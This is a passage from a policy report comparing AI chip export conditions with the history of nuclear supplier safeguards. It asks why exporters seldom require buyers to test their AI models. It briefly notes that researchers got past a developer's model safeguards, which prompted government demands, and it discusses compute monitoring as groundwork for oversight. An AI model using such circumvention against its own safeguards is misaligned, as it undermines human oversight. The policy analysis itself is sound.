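For other dual-use goods, governments refused 487 applications in 2024 and granted about 18,500 individual licences, a refusal rate of roughly 2.6%. Surveillance exporters were therefore refused at a slightly higher rate. The Commission does not give reasons for the refusals, so some may have been unrelated to human rights. The figures also omit companies that expected a refusal and never applied.

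Human Rights Watch's *Looking the Other Way* (2026) argues that the rule is too weak. Governments must "consider" a buyer's human rights record but can still approve the sale. Exporters must report risks even though doing so could lose them business, and EU guidelines only recommend that they look for warning signs. The organisation requested licensing data from all 27 member states and got it from seven. The data shows that Bulgaria allowed exports of hacking software, interception systems or both to Azerbaijan in 2022, and that Poland allowed exports of interception systems to Rwanda in 2023. Azerbaijan and Rwanda both have a record of spying on critics. The Polish ministry replied that its review had found no risk of misuse. The data doesn't name the companies or final users, so it cannot show whether anyone used these exports to commit abuses.

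AI chips such as the GB300 fall outside Article 5 because they aren't specially designed for covert surveillance, even if a secret police force buys them. Sweden's authority says some tools for extracting data from locked phones may fall outside the controls for the same reason. A safety condition would need a different test, such as the number of chips or the size of the models the buyer plans to train.

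The European experience also suggests that requiring officials to weigh a risk changes few decisions. Polish officials could consider Rwanda's record and still approve the sale. They would have less discretion under a condition that blocked any export that failed a specific test.

### Could one of these governments act alone?

Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands could each add conditions that the United States has not set, even when a sale also falls under American jurisdiction. If a product needs both Dutch and American licences, it ships only when both governments agree, so the stricter one prevails. The difficulty for all three exporters is that their customers are some way removed from the people who train models.

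| Exporter | Product | Usual buyer | Alternative suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines | Chip manufacturers such as TSMC | None |
| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory | Chip designers such as Nvidia | Micron, an American company |
| Taiwan | Finished AI processors | Chip designers such as Nvidia | Samsung and Intel, both well behind TSMC |
| China | Ascend chips and rented computing power | Governments and companies that run AI | Nvidia and AMD |

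Suppose the Dutch government allowed ASML to ship a machine to TSMC only if the resulting chips went to developers who tested their models. TSMC would have to impose that condition on Nvidia, Nvidia on a server maker, and the server maker on Humain in Riyadh. The Dutch government would have no contract with Humain and no access to its models. If Humain broke the condition, the Dutch could punish only TSMC, by withholding machines or maintenance.

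Taiwan is closer to AI developers than the Netherlands is, but also more exposed to American pressure. It relies on the United States for arms, and American companies buy most of its AI processors, so they would be the first affected by a new condition. TSMC has also begun making Nvidia processors in Arizona, where Taiwanese export law does not apply to sales. The Netherlands has no competitor for its most advanced chipmaking machines and has the backing of the rest of the EU, but ASML needs American parts. The Dutch could probably hold out longest in a dispute, but they have the weakest connection to the developers they would want to influence.

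*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, and proposes refusing advanced chips to states without certified AI regulation. The plan builds on American export controls and would require suppliers to act together. If Taiwan, South Korea or the Netherlands tried it without American support, the attempt would probably end as quickly as Taiwan's restrictions on chip exports to South Africa did.

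Of the four, only China could attach safety conditions to finished AI chips without American cooperation. Huawei deals directly with the governments that will use its chips, and the Chinese state could order it to include a testing clause. But Huawei is still trying to win its first large foreign customers, mostly against better American products, and a clause that let Beijing inspect those customers' models would make that harder.

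The EU has more freedom over its own AI exports. The Commission was due to begin evaluating the dual-use regulation in 2026, and lawmakers could use that evaluation to extend the regulation to models that European companies such as France's Mistral sell abroad. A licence could then require tests from the company that built the model, which is able to run them.

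## How nuclear suppliers came to put safeguards before sales

No government is publicly known to have refused to sell AI chips because it doubted that the buyer would develop or deploy AI safely. Nuclear exporters were once nearly as reluctant to lose a sale, but in 1992 the main ones agreed to supply countries without nuclear weapons only if those countries accepted inspections of all their nuclear activities. It took the exporters 18 years to reach that agreement, and in 2008 they made a large exception for India.

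The inspectors come from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. They check records, seals and measurements to confirm that nuclear material has not gone into weapons. Suppliers argued for years about how much these checks, known as safeguards, should cover. Project safeguards cover only the plant and material that a supplier sold, while full-scope safeguards cover everything nuclear in the buyer's country, including plants it built without help. In a chip deal, both would count as security conditions because they guard against weapons use. But full-scope safeguards resemble a safety condition in that they apply to the buyer's whole programme, not just the goods.

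### Rival sellers and India's test

Governments worried most about enrichment and reprocessing. Enrichment plants make uranium usable as reactor fuel, and reprocessing plants recover plutonium from used fuel, but both can also produce material for a bomb.

American companies had long led the reactor market, but by the early 1970s French and West German companies were competing for orders. A supplier could improve its offer by adding an enrichment or reprocessing plant, or by demanding less inspection. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 obliged its members to put safeguards on nuclear exports, but France had refused to sign and West Germany had not yet ratified it. In March 1974 American officials warned that other suppliers might ignore their common list of controlled goods if they feared France would sell the same items without safeguards, according to the National Security Archive's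 *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014).

Two months later India exploded a nuclear device. The plutonium came from a Canadian research reactor that used American heavy water. Canada had supplied the reactor without safeguards, partly because the two countries made the deal before the IAEA existed (Stewart 2025, *Finally a functional regime*). Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, admitted to Canada's foreign minister that American safeguards had been "lousy" too.

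Canada went furthest in response. It suspended nuclear cooperation with India within days. In 1977 it also stopped shipping uranium to the European Community and Japan until they accepted tighter terms, even though both were among its best customers.

### The London talks

Kissinger did not want the United States to act alone, so it invited Canada, France, Japan, the United Kingdom, West Germany and the Soviet Union to secret talks, which began in London in April 1975. The participants became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

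France had the most bargaining power, because West Germany would take part only if all the key suppliers did, and American officials expected Japan to take the same position. France bought highly enriched uranium from the United States, which gave Washington some leverage, but Kissinger chose to reassure the French. He promised in writing that the group would decide by consensus and that its rules would not affect existing contracts, which protected sales that French companies had already arranged.

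Canada and the United Kingdom wanted full-scope safeguards. By September 1975 British officials believed that four of the seven governments supported them and that two more would follow if France agreed. France refused, mainly for political reasons. It saw full-scope safeguards as a way to impose a treaty it had rejected, and it did not want developing countries to accuse it of joining a cartel. Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, also complained to Kissinger about "crass business interests" that regarded proliferation as insoluble and wanted to keep selling.

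But French officials saw a use for common rules. Stewart quotes their wish to avoid "distortions" between suppliers seeking commercial advantage. A careful exporter loses less business if its rivals have to follow the same rules.

In November 1975, the seven suppliers completed guidelines that required buyers to promise not to make nuclear explosives and to accept IAEA safeguards on listed items. The suppliers also agreed to show restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. The guidelines did not require full-scope safeguards.

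### Brazil, South Korea and Pakistan

While the talks were under way, West Germany made the largest of the disputed sales. In June 1975 it agreed to supply Brazil with up to eight reactors, along with enrichment and reprocessing technology, in a deal worth billions of dollars. The United States persuaded West Germany to tighten the safeguards but could not stop the sale, even after President Carter took office in 1977 and pressed harder. West German reactor builders needed foreign orders, and their government did not want a reputation for breaking contracts.

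France had sold reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan. To stop the Korean sale, the United States mainly pressured the buyer, which depended on American troops and on American loans for its next reactor. South Korea cancelled the purchase in January 1976, so France lost a small contract without having to decide whether to break it.

Pakistan would not cancel the purchase, so the decision fell to France. The French at first defended the sale by pointing to the strict safeguards they had attached. But President Giscard d'Estaing worried more about proliferation than his predecessors had, and the Carter administration made the plant a priority. According to Stewart, France told Pakistan in March 1977 that it would not deliver the plant.

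France had announced in December 1976 that it would sell no more reprocessing plants, and West Germany made a similar announcement six months later. Both governments gave up future sales more readily than signed ones. France eventually broke its contract with Pakistan, but that contract was worth far less than West Germany's package for Brazil, and Pakistan's interest in a bomb was harder to deny than Brazil's.

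### The American law of 1978

Congress then required full-scope safeguards without waiting for the other suppliers. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 gave American exporters two years before they had to stop supplying any country that had no nuclear weapons and refused such safeguards. Unlike the London guidelines, the law applied to existing contracts.

The hardest case was the Tarapur power station in India, which the United States had promised in 1963 to supply with fuel. Carter approved further shipments in 1980 to protect relations with India after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and an attempt in the Senate to stop him failed by two votes. In 1982 the United States gave up the business to France, and India still got its fuel without accepting full-scope safeguards.

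The full group of suppliers did not meet between September 1977 and March 1991. France feared that another meeting would anger developing countries, and the Carter administration had turned to a separate international study of reprocessing.

Individual governments still gave up some sales. British officials discovered that Pakistan was buying inverters, ordinary industrial devices that can also regulate the power supply to enrichment centrifuges. In October 1978 an official at the Department of Trade accepted an export control on inverters despite strong misgivings about its effect on other trade. The United Kingdom then asked the United States, West Germany, the Netherlands, France and Switzerland to do the same. The sales were small, but because governments had no forum for such requests, even patchy controls on goods of this kind took years.

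### Agreement in 1992

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors uncovered a secret nuclear weapons programme in Iraq. The suppliers had resumed meeting that March, and in April 1992 they made full-scope safeguards a condition of all significant new exports to countries without nuclear weapons.

The shock of Iraq helped, but Stewart regards France's decision to join the NPT as central. With the Cold War over, staying outside the treaty brought France little and damaged its credibility on disarmament. Iraq was also an odd argument for requiring full-scope safeguards, because as an NPT member it had already accepted them and had still hidden part of its programme. The suppliers' new controls on dual-use goods addressed that problem more directly.

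Suppliers also stood to lose far fewer sales from the rule in 1992 than they would have in 1975. Most members already had some version of it in national law or policy. Most buyers had joined the NPT, which obliges them to accept full-scope safeguards, and reactor orders had been scarce since the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. The suppliers were mainly giving up sales to India, Pakistan and Israel.

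### The waiver for India

Suppliers found even those sales hard to give up. The 1992 rule allowed them to honour old contracts and to make exceptions on safety grounds. Russia used the old-contract provision to build reactors in India and the safety exception to send fuel to Tarapur. China, which joined the group in 2004, later sold Pakistan more reactors and said an earlier agreement covered them.

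The United States sought a much broader exception. President George W. Bush wanted India as a partner in balancing China, and American companies hoped for reactor orders. India offered to put 14 of its 22 power reactors under safeguards but would keep the rest, and its weapons programme, closed to inspectors. The group still decided by consensus, so any of its 45 members could have blocked the waiver. Austria, Ireland, New Zealand and other governments resisted, but they gave way in September 2008 after heavy American lobbying and a statement from India reaffirming its voluntary moratorium on nuclear tests.

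The National Security Archive describes the waiver as an exception that "haunts the nonproliferation regime". France signed a nuclear agreement with India within weeks of the waiver, and Russia agreed to build more reactors there before the end of the year. A decade later, American companies had still not built a reactor in India.

### Softer terms for Saudi Arabia

The United States is now relaxing its terms. It signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with Saudi Arabia in July 2026. The agreement will probably come into force in December, according to *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) from AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf states. The Senate was due to vote in early December on a resolution to block it, but according to Zengerle's *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact* (2026), the resolution had little chance of winning majorities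 in both chambers.

Saudi Arabia has had a full-scope safeguards agreement since 2009, so it already meets the 1992 rule. The dispute is over two stricter terms that the United States obtained from the UAE. One is the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and lets them look for undeclared sites. The other is a promise not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel.

| | UAE, 2009 | Saudi Arabia, 2026 |
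|---|---|---|
| Full-scope safeguards | Yes | Yes |
| Additional Protocol | Required | Not required; extra inspections only where the two countries cooperate |
| Enrichment | Given up | Two-year joint study of whether it would be commercially viable |

The Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026), which draws on the texts sent to Congress, notes that the deal could permit enrichment to 20%. The crown prince has said that Saudi Arabia would build a bomb if Iran did. *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026) cites Wall Street Journal reporting that, if a study does not support enrichment, Saudi Arabia will be free to pursue it alone or with another country after ten years. The UAE may also seek the same concession, because it can ask to renegotiate if Washington gives a neighbour better terms.

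Money is a large part of the explanation. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) announced the nuclear deal with Saudi Arabia alongside an AI memorandum and a Saudi promise to invest almost $1 trillion in the United States. In WNYC's *Trump administration signs commercial nuclear deal with Saudi Arabia*, Democratic congressman Brad Sherman objected to risking proliferation "just because U.S. companies stand to make a profit".

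Saudi Arabia may turn to Russia's Rosatom or South Korea's KEPCO even if the deal is approved. This possibility weakens the argument the administration can make that a refusal would send Riyadh to those suppliers and leave Washington with less influence. In a November 2026 brief urging senators to vote the deal down, the Arms Control Association expects American reactors to cost more and take longer to build, and cites reports that a confidential letter lets Saudi Arabia choose foreign companies with more competitive terms. It adds that selling enrichment technology to a country without the Additional Protocol would conflict with a Suppliers Group guideline that the United States championed.

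A day after the US energy secretary signed the deal, Trump threatened to withhold it, writing that it was "totally subject to" Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several countries have recognised Israel. This condition was strategic and unrelated to inspections, and it does not appear in the agreement.

### Commerce, strategy and American pressure

Gheorghe's *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019) gives the best-developed commercial explanation. Suppliers compete above all for market share, so buyers can play them off against one another to get looser terms as well as lower prices. A supplier known for strict rules risks losing contracts. Only great powers can stop this, by organising the sellers into a cartel, and they do so best when their rivalry is mild or one of them dominates. Gheorghe traced the suppliers of 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors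 and 254 enrichment or reprocessing plants. Sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants fell sharply after 1975, when the United States and the Soviet Union began to cooperate.

Other scholars explain nuclear exports mainly by strategy. Kroenig (2009), in *Exporting the Bomb*, argues that governments give sensitive nuclear help when the buyer's bomb would threaten a rival more than it would threaten them. Matthew Fuhrmann's book *Atomic Assistance* (2012) finds that civilian nuclear suppliers also tend to trade with allies and with countries that share their enemies. Strategy explains the Indian waiver better than commerce does, since the United States sold little after putting so much diplomatic effort into it.

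American pressure mattered too, but it did not always work. It succeeded with South Korea and helped change French policy on Pakistan. West Germany kept its contract with Brazil even though it relied on American troops.

Gheorghe calls the Suppliers Group "highly effective" from 1975, which is hard to reconcile with its failure to meet for more than 13 years. French and West German decisions to stop selling reprocessing plants, and weak demand for reactors, probably explain much of the fall in sales. The record suggests that suppliers will give up sales for a shared aim, but most readily when their rivals accept the same limit and they would lose few orders. They are also quick to make exceptions for a buyer they want as an ally.

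### How chips differ from reactors

Chip exporters can coordinate more easily than nuclear suppliers could. Belfield, who proposes a chip agreement on the nuclear model, counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each dual-use item that the Suppliers Group controls, far more than at many steps of the AI supply chain. In 1975 France could block a rule that most suppliers wanted, but no ally has a similar veto over American chip licences. Huawei also cannot yet replace Nvidia for large orders.

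But this concentration also means that little happens if the US government is not interested. When Kissinger stopped pressing for full-scope safeguards, Canada and the United Kingdom kept advocating them, and they had their own reactors and uranium to withhold. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands would find it much harder to do the same with chips.

Refusing to sell AI chips also means giving up more sales than refusing to sell reactors did, because demand for chips is enormous, whereas few countries were ordering reactors by 1992. But chip buyers need to return to their suppliers sooner. A reactor can run for decades on fuel from a new supplier, as Tarapur did, while a developer that wants to stay near the frontier needs new processors every few years. An exporter could therefore make the next order depend on how the buyer has used the last one.

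Nuclear suppliers also agreed on the danger. Despite their rivalry, neither the United States nor the Soviet Union wanted more countries to have the bomb, and India's test showed how a civilian export could lead to one. Governments agree less about what an untested AI model might do. Many of the harms they fear most, such as a criminal using a model for a cyberattack, could also come from models trained in the exporting country. No recipient of exported chips has yet caused a disaster that would lead them to agree.

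Finally, the suppliers could rely on the IAEA, which already had trained inspectors, legal agreements with buyers and something definite to measure. It treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount needed for one bomb. A government selling a reactor could require the buyer to sign an agreement with the agency. For AI, the United States has CAISI, which tested Anthropic's safeguards in June 2026, but no international body has the right to enter a data centre in Riyadh and examine a model. Governments also have not agreed on a test result that should stop a sale.

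## Why exporters choose the conditions they do

Governments that export AI chips have obtained many terms from buyers, but very few concern how the buyers develop or use AI. The table below compares the main cases. "Demanded" means a government asked for the term, according to an official text or press reports. "Published" means the wording is public. "Enforced" means officials visibly withheld something, made a check or forced a change because of the term. A dash means nobody has reported such a term.

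| Case | Commercial | Strategic | Security | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G42 and Microsoft, 2023–24 | – | Demanded, enforced | Demanded, enforced | "Responsible AI" promise between two companies, content unknown |
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | – | Demanded, published | Demanded, published | Half a condition (permission to train frontier models), published |
| H20 sales to China, August 2025 | Demanded | – | – | – |
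| Taiwan and South Africa, September 2025 | – | Demanded, suspended after two days | – | – |
| UAE framework and Gulf licences, 2025 | Demanded, published, enforced | – | Demanded, partly published | – |
| H200 sales to China, January 2026 | Demanded, published | – | Demanded, published | – |
| Draft worldwide rule, March 2026 | Drafted, withdrawn | – | Drafted, withdrawn | – |
| Anthropic's models, June 2026 | – | – | Demanded, partly published, enforced | Demanded, partly published, probably enforced |
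| UAE upgrade, July 2026 | Earlier promise renewed | Demanded, published | Lapsed with the licences | – |
| Rented-computing rule, November 2026 | – | – | Demanded, published | – |
| Qatar, November 2026 | Investment agreed in 2025 | – | Demanded, partly published | – |
| Huawei's offers abroad, 2025–26 | – | – | – | – |

Only one entry in the safety column was visibly enforced, and it applied to an American developer, not a chip buyer. The security column includes rules that governments published but didn't always enforce. In May 2025, Commerce announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, leaving a gap that let Chinese companies receive advanced chips outside China. It issued guidance to close the gap a year later. An industry source cited in The Standard's *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms* estimated that hundreds of thousands of chips had been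 shipped in the meantime.

### Gains that officials can point to

An exporting government gets the full benefit of an investment, but it shares the benefit of a safety test with other countries. If the UAE pays for a data centre in Texas, the jobs and taxes are American, and the commerce secretary can publicly take credit for the building. If G42 tests a model and repairs a fault that would have helped criminals break into hospital networks, hospitals everywhere are safer, but the government can't show the public the attacks this prevented. Requiring the test also uses bargaining power that the exporter could have used to get the data centre.

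The UAE framework fits this explanation well, since Commerce reportedly held back chips until the investments were final. Officials also justify sales by pointing to benefits at home. When BIS opened H200 sales to China, its head, Jeffrey Kessler, said in a BIS press release that the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

But an exporter can still gain by paying for a benefit that other countries share. The United States has about a quarter of the world economy. Suppose a testing clause cost it $1 billion in lost investment and prevented $10 billion of damage, spread across countries in proportion to their economies. The United States would avoid about $2.5 billion of that damage and come out about $1.5 billion ahead. Belfield suggests another selfish motive, which is that a country that regulates its own AI developers will not want to supply a "compute haven", where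 lax rules attract AI development much as low taxes attract profits.

Anthropic's case doesn't fit this pattern, because Commerce asked the company for better safeguards and, as far as anyone has reported, no money, even though the safeguards benefited computer users in every country. Officials could easily picture Fable 5 helping someone attack American networks, but they have had no comparable warning, at least in public, about a model trained in the Gulf. The conditions seem to depend more on whether officials see a danger to their own country than on how widely the benefits spread.

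### Organised companies and absent advocates

Chip companies deal with BIS constantly because they need its licences. People who worry about untested models have no licences to apply for and no sales figures to present. Nvidia fought the Diffusion Rule, and Jensen Huang persuaded Trump to lower the government's proposed share of H20 revenue from 20% to 15%. When BIS allowed H200 sales, Nvidia said, "We applaud President Trump's decision" (Associated Press, via Newsday).

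The November 2026 rule on rented computing is harder to explain by lobbying, because it restricted many of Nvidia's customers. BIS issued it as an interim final rule, so companies could comment only after it was issued. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) says agencies often reserve that form for emergencies. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026), called the rule "the latest sign" of the Huang affair's influence on policy. Morrison Foerster mentions predictions of intense scrutiny from Congress.

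The explanation is still weak even if Nvidia had lost its influence that week, because a safety term should then have become easier to add too, and no one added one.

Nvidia probably had little reason to fight a safety condition. It was willing to give up a quarter of its H200 revenue from China, and a clause requiring the buyer to test its models would have cost it much less, unless the buyer walked away over it. Industry pressure helps explain how strict the controls were at different times, but the absence of safety terms has more to do with the fact that nobody in the negotiations was responsible for asking for them.

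### What an inspector can count

*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) argues that what officials can count, such as dollars, chips and servers, has shaped much of American AI policy. Agencies write export controls as numerical thresholds, enforce them through shipping licences and audit them by inspecting infrastructure. These methods work for computing power but not for a buyer's intentions. Gupta and Reddie think officials gradually came to treat computing power as the danger itself. Because the Commerce Department had never defined the harm it wanted to prevent, it could drop the Diffusion Rule and allow H200 sales without showing that the danger had passed.

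The laboratory tests on H200s fit this account, since they measure the chip precisely but don't cover what the buyer trains on it. But officials have also set conditions that they couldn't quantify and could barely check. Under the Diffusion Rule, for example, they asked trusted buyers for a credible plan to respect human rights.

G42's break with China was also less clear than the discarded Huawei servers suggest. Beijing had retaliated when other countries removed Chinese equipment, but it did not publicly object this time, which CSIS thought might point to a quiet agreement. In February 2024 the Emirati state telecoms company e& signed a new agreement with Huawei that covered data centres. As of 2021, e& owned 40% of Khazna, the main developer of Microsoft's AI data centres in the UAE. BIS still licensed the chips for Microsoft's facility.

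Evaluators can also quantify some safety results, as they did for Fable 5's new classifier. Deciding in advance which result should stop a sale is harder. A trade official can easily check whether a buyer has spent a promised billion dollars, but one who declares a model too dangerous has to defend that judgement to an angry customer.

### Asking for more than the law at home

American officials would find it awkward to make Humain test its models when President Trump's order on testing lets American developers decline. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a scheme in which member states would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of AI with poorer members, and use export controls to stop non-members from undercutting the rules. This would avoid the problem because buyers would face standards that the exporters had already accepted.

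The American record since 2025 fits this explanation. Testing is voluntary at home, and no chip sales are known to include testing terms. In other areas, though, exporters often demand more abroad than at home. Under the Diffusion Rule, a company could buy chips for use in Virginia without meeting the security terms that BIS set for trusted buyers in Warsaw. The United States also asked other countries to open all their nuclear activities to inspectors while keeping its own weapons plants closed.

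A domestic law doesn't guarantee an export condition either. China assesses chatbots before they are released at home, but nobody has reported a similar term in Huawei's offers. The EU's AI Act presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 operations pose systemic risk (Gomes 2026, *The Open-Weight Paradox*), but no known Dutch licence for ASML's machines refers to those models. A domestic law would make an export condition much easier to defend, but officials would still have to want to impose one.

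### Fear of losing the buyer

Taiwan suspended its restrictions on chip exports to South Africa within two days, partly out of concern for TSMC's reputation. The US government responded to Huawei's bid in Egypt by assembling a rival bid. Both cases suggest that competition for buyers restrains exporters.

The Gulf deals suggest that fear of losing the sale is not what keeps exporters from attaching safety conditions. The UAE agreed to finance data centres in the United States as large as its own, then waited months for chips. Evaluating a model costs a tiny fraction of what building a data centre does, so a government afraid of making any costly demand would have dropped the investment terms first. Huawei could not have filled the order anyway, and CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* puts more emphasis on the risk of how countries would adapt over the long run.

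Fear of falling behind China may matter more than fear of losing a particular sale. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for giving up safety oversight in the hope of a technological lead. It argues that such leads are short and the risks permanent. Officials who give up oversight at home for this reason are unlikely to use their bargaining power to demand it abroad, even when the buyer has no other supplier.

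### Who writes the terms

An exporter's demands depend partly on which officials are in charge. Biden's officials did not ask chip buyers to invest, while Howard Lutnick made chip sales to the UAE conditional on investment. The Treasury helped write the November 2026 rule, which takes a customer's ownership into account, as Treasury sanctions do.

The change of personnel between administrations explains why Washington went from protecting chips to charging for them. But neither administration is known to have required a chip buyer to test its models, though both had testing specialists inside the Commerce Department.

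A more likely reason for that shared omission is that BIS approves a chip shipment before the buyer trains the model, so officials can examine only the chips, the building and the customer. In June 2026, by contrast, the model already existed and researchers had got past its safeguards, so officials asked for better ones.

### Control, diffusion and leverage

In late 2024 Sam Winter-Levy interviewed dozens of officials, company staff and academics about American AI exports. Winter-Levy sorted their views into three strategies in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a Washington think tank.

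Supporters of control want to keep the best chips and the weights of leading models in the United States and a few allied countries. They are mostly national security officials and analysts who expect AI to become much more powerful within a few years. One of them, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, asked whether Americans wanted AI infrastructure "controlled by some capricious Middle Eastern dictatorship". Some people who worry about AI safety also favour control, because each additional country developing frontier AI makes it harder for the others to slow down and test.

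Supporters of diffusion want to sell widely and quickly so that customers come to rely on American technology. Winter-Levy found them mainly in business and among analysts who expect AI to change economies gradually. Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed controls on model weights, and chipmakers were sceptical of wider controls on hardware.

Under a strategy of leverage, the exporting government would trade chips for concessions, country by country. Its supporters included advocates of international AI safety standards and foreign policy specialists who wanted influence over countries that deal with both Washington and Beijing. Among the safety advocates were O'Keefe and Lennart Heim, then an analyst at the think tank RAND. A government that wanted chips might have to promise to report AI incidents, set up a national safety institute or hold its companies to international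 commitments. Small orders would generally be exempt. People in Washington were already proposing safety conditions before BIS published the Diffusion Rule.

The two strategies that appeal to safety advocates, control and leverage, both serve them poorly. Under control, the buyer gets no chips and so signs no conditions. Under leverage, safety advocates need the support of officials who want something else from the same buyer. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) lists demands that a government might make in such bargaining, including lower tariffs, more military spending and looser regulation of American technology companies. An exporter that demanded looser regulation could end up using chips to weaken the buyer's AI rules. The same analysis warns that the State and Commerce Departments lack the staff for dozens of separate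 negotiations. Overstretched negotiators would probably drop the terms that take longest to define, such as tests of future models.

Winter-Levy predicted that Trump would seek economic and diplomatic concessions and show little interest in safety norms, which is largely what happened. Winter-Levy also thought Trump might not bargain hard in the Gulf because of his personal ties there. That was less accurate in 2025, when the UAE had to wait for its chips, than in July 2026, when it gave little new in return for its upgrade.

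The administration has since used all three strategies at once, bargaining in the Gulf, promoting full-stack packages and restricting rented computing. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, describes a "dual-track approach" that combines tighter access to chips with exports of American technology and even security standards.

According to Winter-Levy, a stark demonstration of a new AI capability would strengthen the case for control. Mythos 5 was such a demonstration, and Commerce first cut off every foreign user. It obtained safety promises from Anthropic only when it was ready to lift the controls. This suggests that safety advocates might have more success asking for conditions when a government is about to relax a ban than when it is approving an ordinary sale.

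### Security conditions as groundwork

Some people who want safer AI would not be troubled by the nearly empty safety column because, they argue, security conditions are already building the reporting and inspection systems that safety conditions would need. Barnett (2026) makes the strongest case for this view in *The Closing Window*. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies catastrophic risks from AI, and wants governments to keep the option of halting AI development. A government that wanted only to slow development, or to require certain safety techniques, would need largely the same infrastructure.

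Barnett also gives a reason to build it soon. Most of the world's AI computing power is in a fairly small number of large data centres, where governments can find it. Once chips have spread widely, governments may never be able to track them all.

Other sources make more limited versions of the argument. Tech Policy Press says the Diffusion Rule's thresholds and reporting duties laid the groundwork for more transparent export controls. CNAS (2024) recommends conditional export licences to encourage companies to develop chip features that could serve AI safety.

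Even so, security conditions would give officials only part of what they need for a safety check on a buyer such as Humain. Officials can use them to learn where the chips are and who is using them, but the terms made public so far give officials no way to find out what a finished model can do or to stop its release.

Barnett acknowledges that close monitoring of training is less useful for rules that rely on legal liability or on companies reporting the results of their own safety work. Most proposed safety conditions on chip sales depend on such reporting. For these conditions, giving an evaluator access to the model matters more than having a complete inventory of chips.

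Counting chips also becomes less useful as training methods improve. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the slowest rate, a model that takes 30,000 chips to train today would take about 1,100 in three years, if training lasted as long. Once trained, a model can run on a handful of chips.

The groundwork is also easy to lose. The July 2026 rule ended the licence conditions that had required G42 to report to BIS. Security conditions are still useful to anyone who wants safety conditions later, especially limits on training. But inspectors who look for missing servers won't learn to evaluate models unless someone gives them that task.

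### Whether exporters should set safety terms

A different objection is that exporters have no right to set safety terms. Gupta and Reddie argue that institutions in rich countries define AI security around frontier models and existential risk, while people in poorer countries more often face biased policing and surveillance by simpler imported systems that nobody is accountable for. To people in those countries, limits on computing power can look like "enforced technological underdevelopment".

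Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, makes a related argument about open-weight models. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of those offer the processors that AI needs. Gomes expects that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative will push people towards smuggled chips, foreign providers and unmonitored private machines. An exporter's safety terms could have the same effect if a country had no means of meeting them. Gomes does propose oversight, through verification built into chips and an international body comparable to the IAEA, so he objects mainly to one country deciding for the rest.

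Supporters of safety conditions take the complaint seriously. Belfield concedes that a chip agreement could attract the same criticism as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, that it unfairly divides countries into those allowed a dangerous capability and those denied it. O'Keefe would let the countries that would receive benefits lead in deciding what those benefits should be.

Safety conditions are most open to the charge of paternalism when they protect only the buyer's own citizens, whose government can decide for them. The charge is weaker when the conditions also protect people in other countries. If a model trained in Riyadh could help someone attack a hospital in Nairobi, the Saudi government can't accept that risk on Kenya's behalf. It isn't obvious that the United States should decide for Kenya either, particularly while it leaves testing voluntary for its own companies.

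Exporters might also use safety as an excuse to help their own industries. Gupta and Reddie argue that this has already happened with security, where debates about threats turned into bargaining over industrial advantage. The November 2026 rule gives buyers some reason for suspicion, since it exempts companies with an American parent from the new licence requirement in Malaysia and Brazil. A safety clause could favour the same companies if it accepted only American evaluators or required buyers to run their models on an American cloud. The wording of any safety clause therefore deserves close reading, but so does the wording of the security clauses that exporters already use.

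Finally, conditions may drive buyers away. Tech Policy Press warns that heavy-handed American controls could alienate the allies Washington needs to shape AI norms. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) notes that controls did not stop DeepSeek from producing a strong model cheaply, through better use of memory and synthetic data. But Chinese companies were still renting and smuggling American chips in 2026, which suggests that better engineering had not removed the need for them.

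Safety conditions can harm diplomatic relations whether or not buyers have another supplier. Supporters of diffusion told Winter-Levy that countries such as India and the UAE, which had tentatively joined international work on AI safety, might abandon it if Washington restricted their access to chips. An industry source said that separate deals or caps for each country would become a "trustometer", a public measure of how much the United States trusted each government. The Emirati official who resented being grouped with Yemen and Pakistan already saw such deals and caps that way. A testing requirement for every large buyer would cause less offence than one for the Gulf alone. But Washington would then have to impose it on its closest allies, and their companies mostly don't need a licence that could carry the requirement.

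## What would make safety conditions more likely

Officials have mostly left safety out of chip deals because nobody in the negotiations was responsible for raising it. An accident, a domestic testing law or a new majority in Congress could give someone that responsibility. Better ways to check how buyers use chips, or an agreement among suppliers, would make safety conditions easier to demand. Events in 2026 offer some evidence on each of these changes.

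### An accident with an American model

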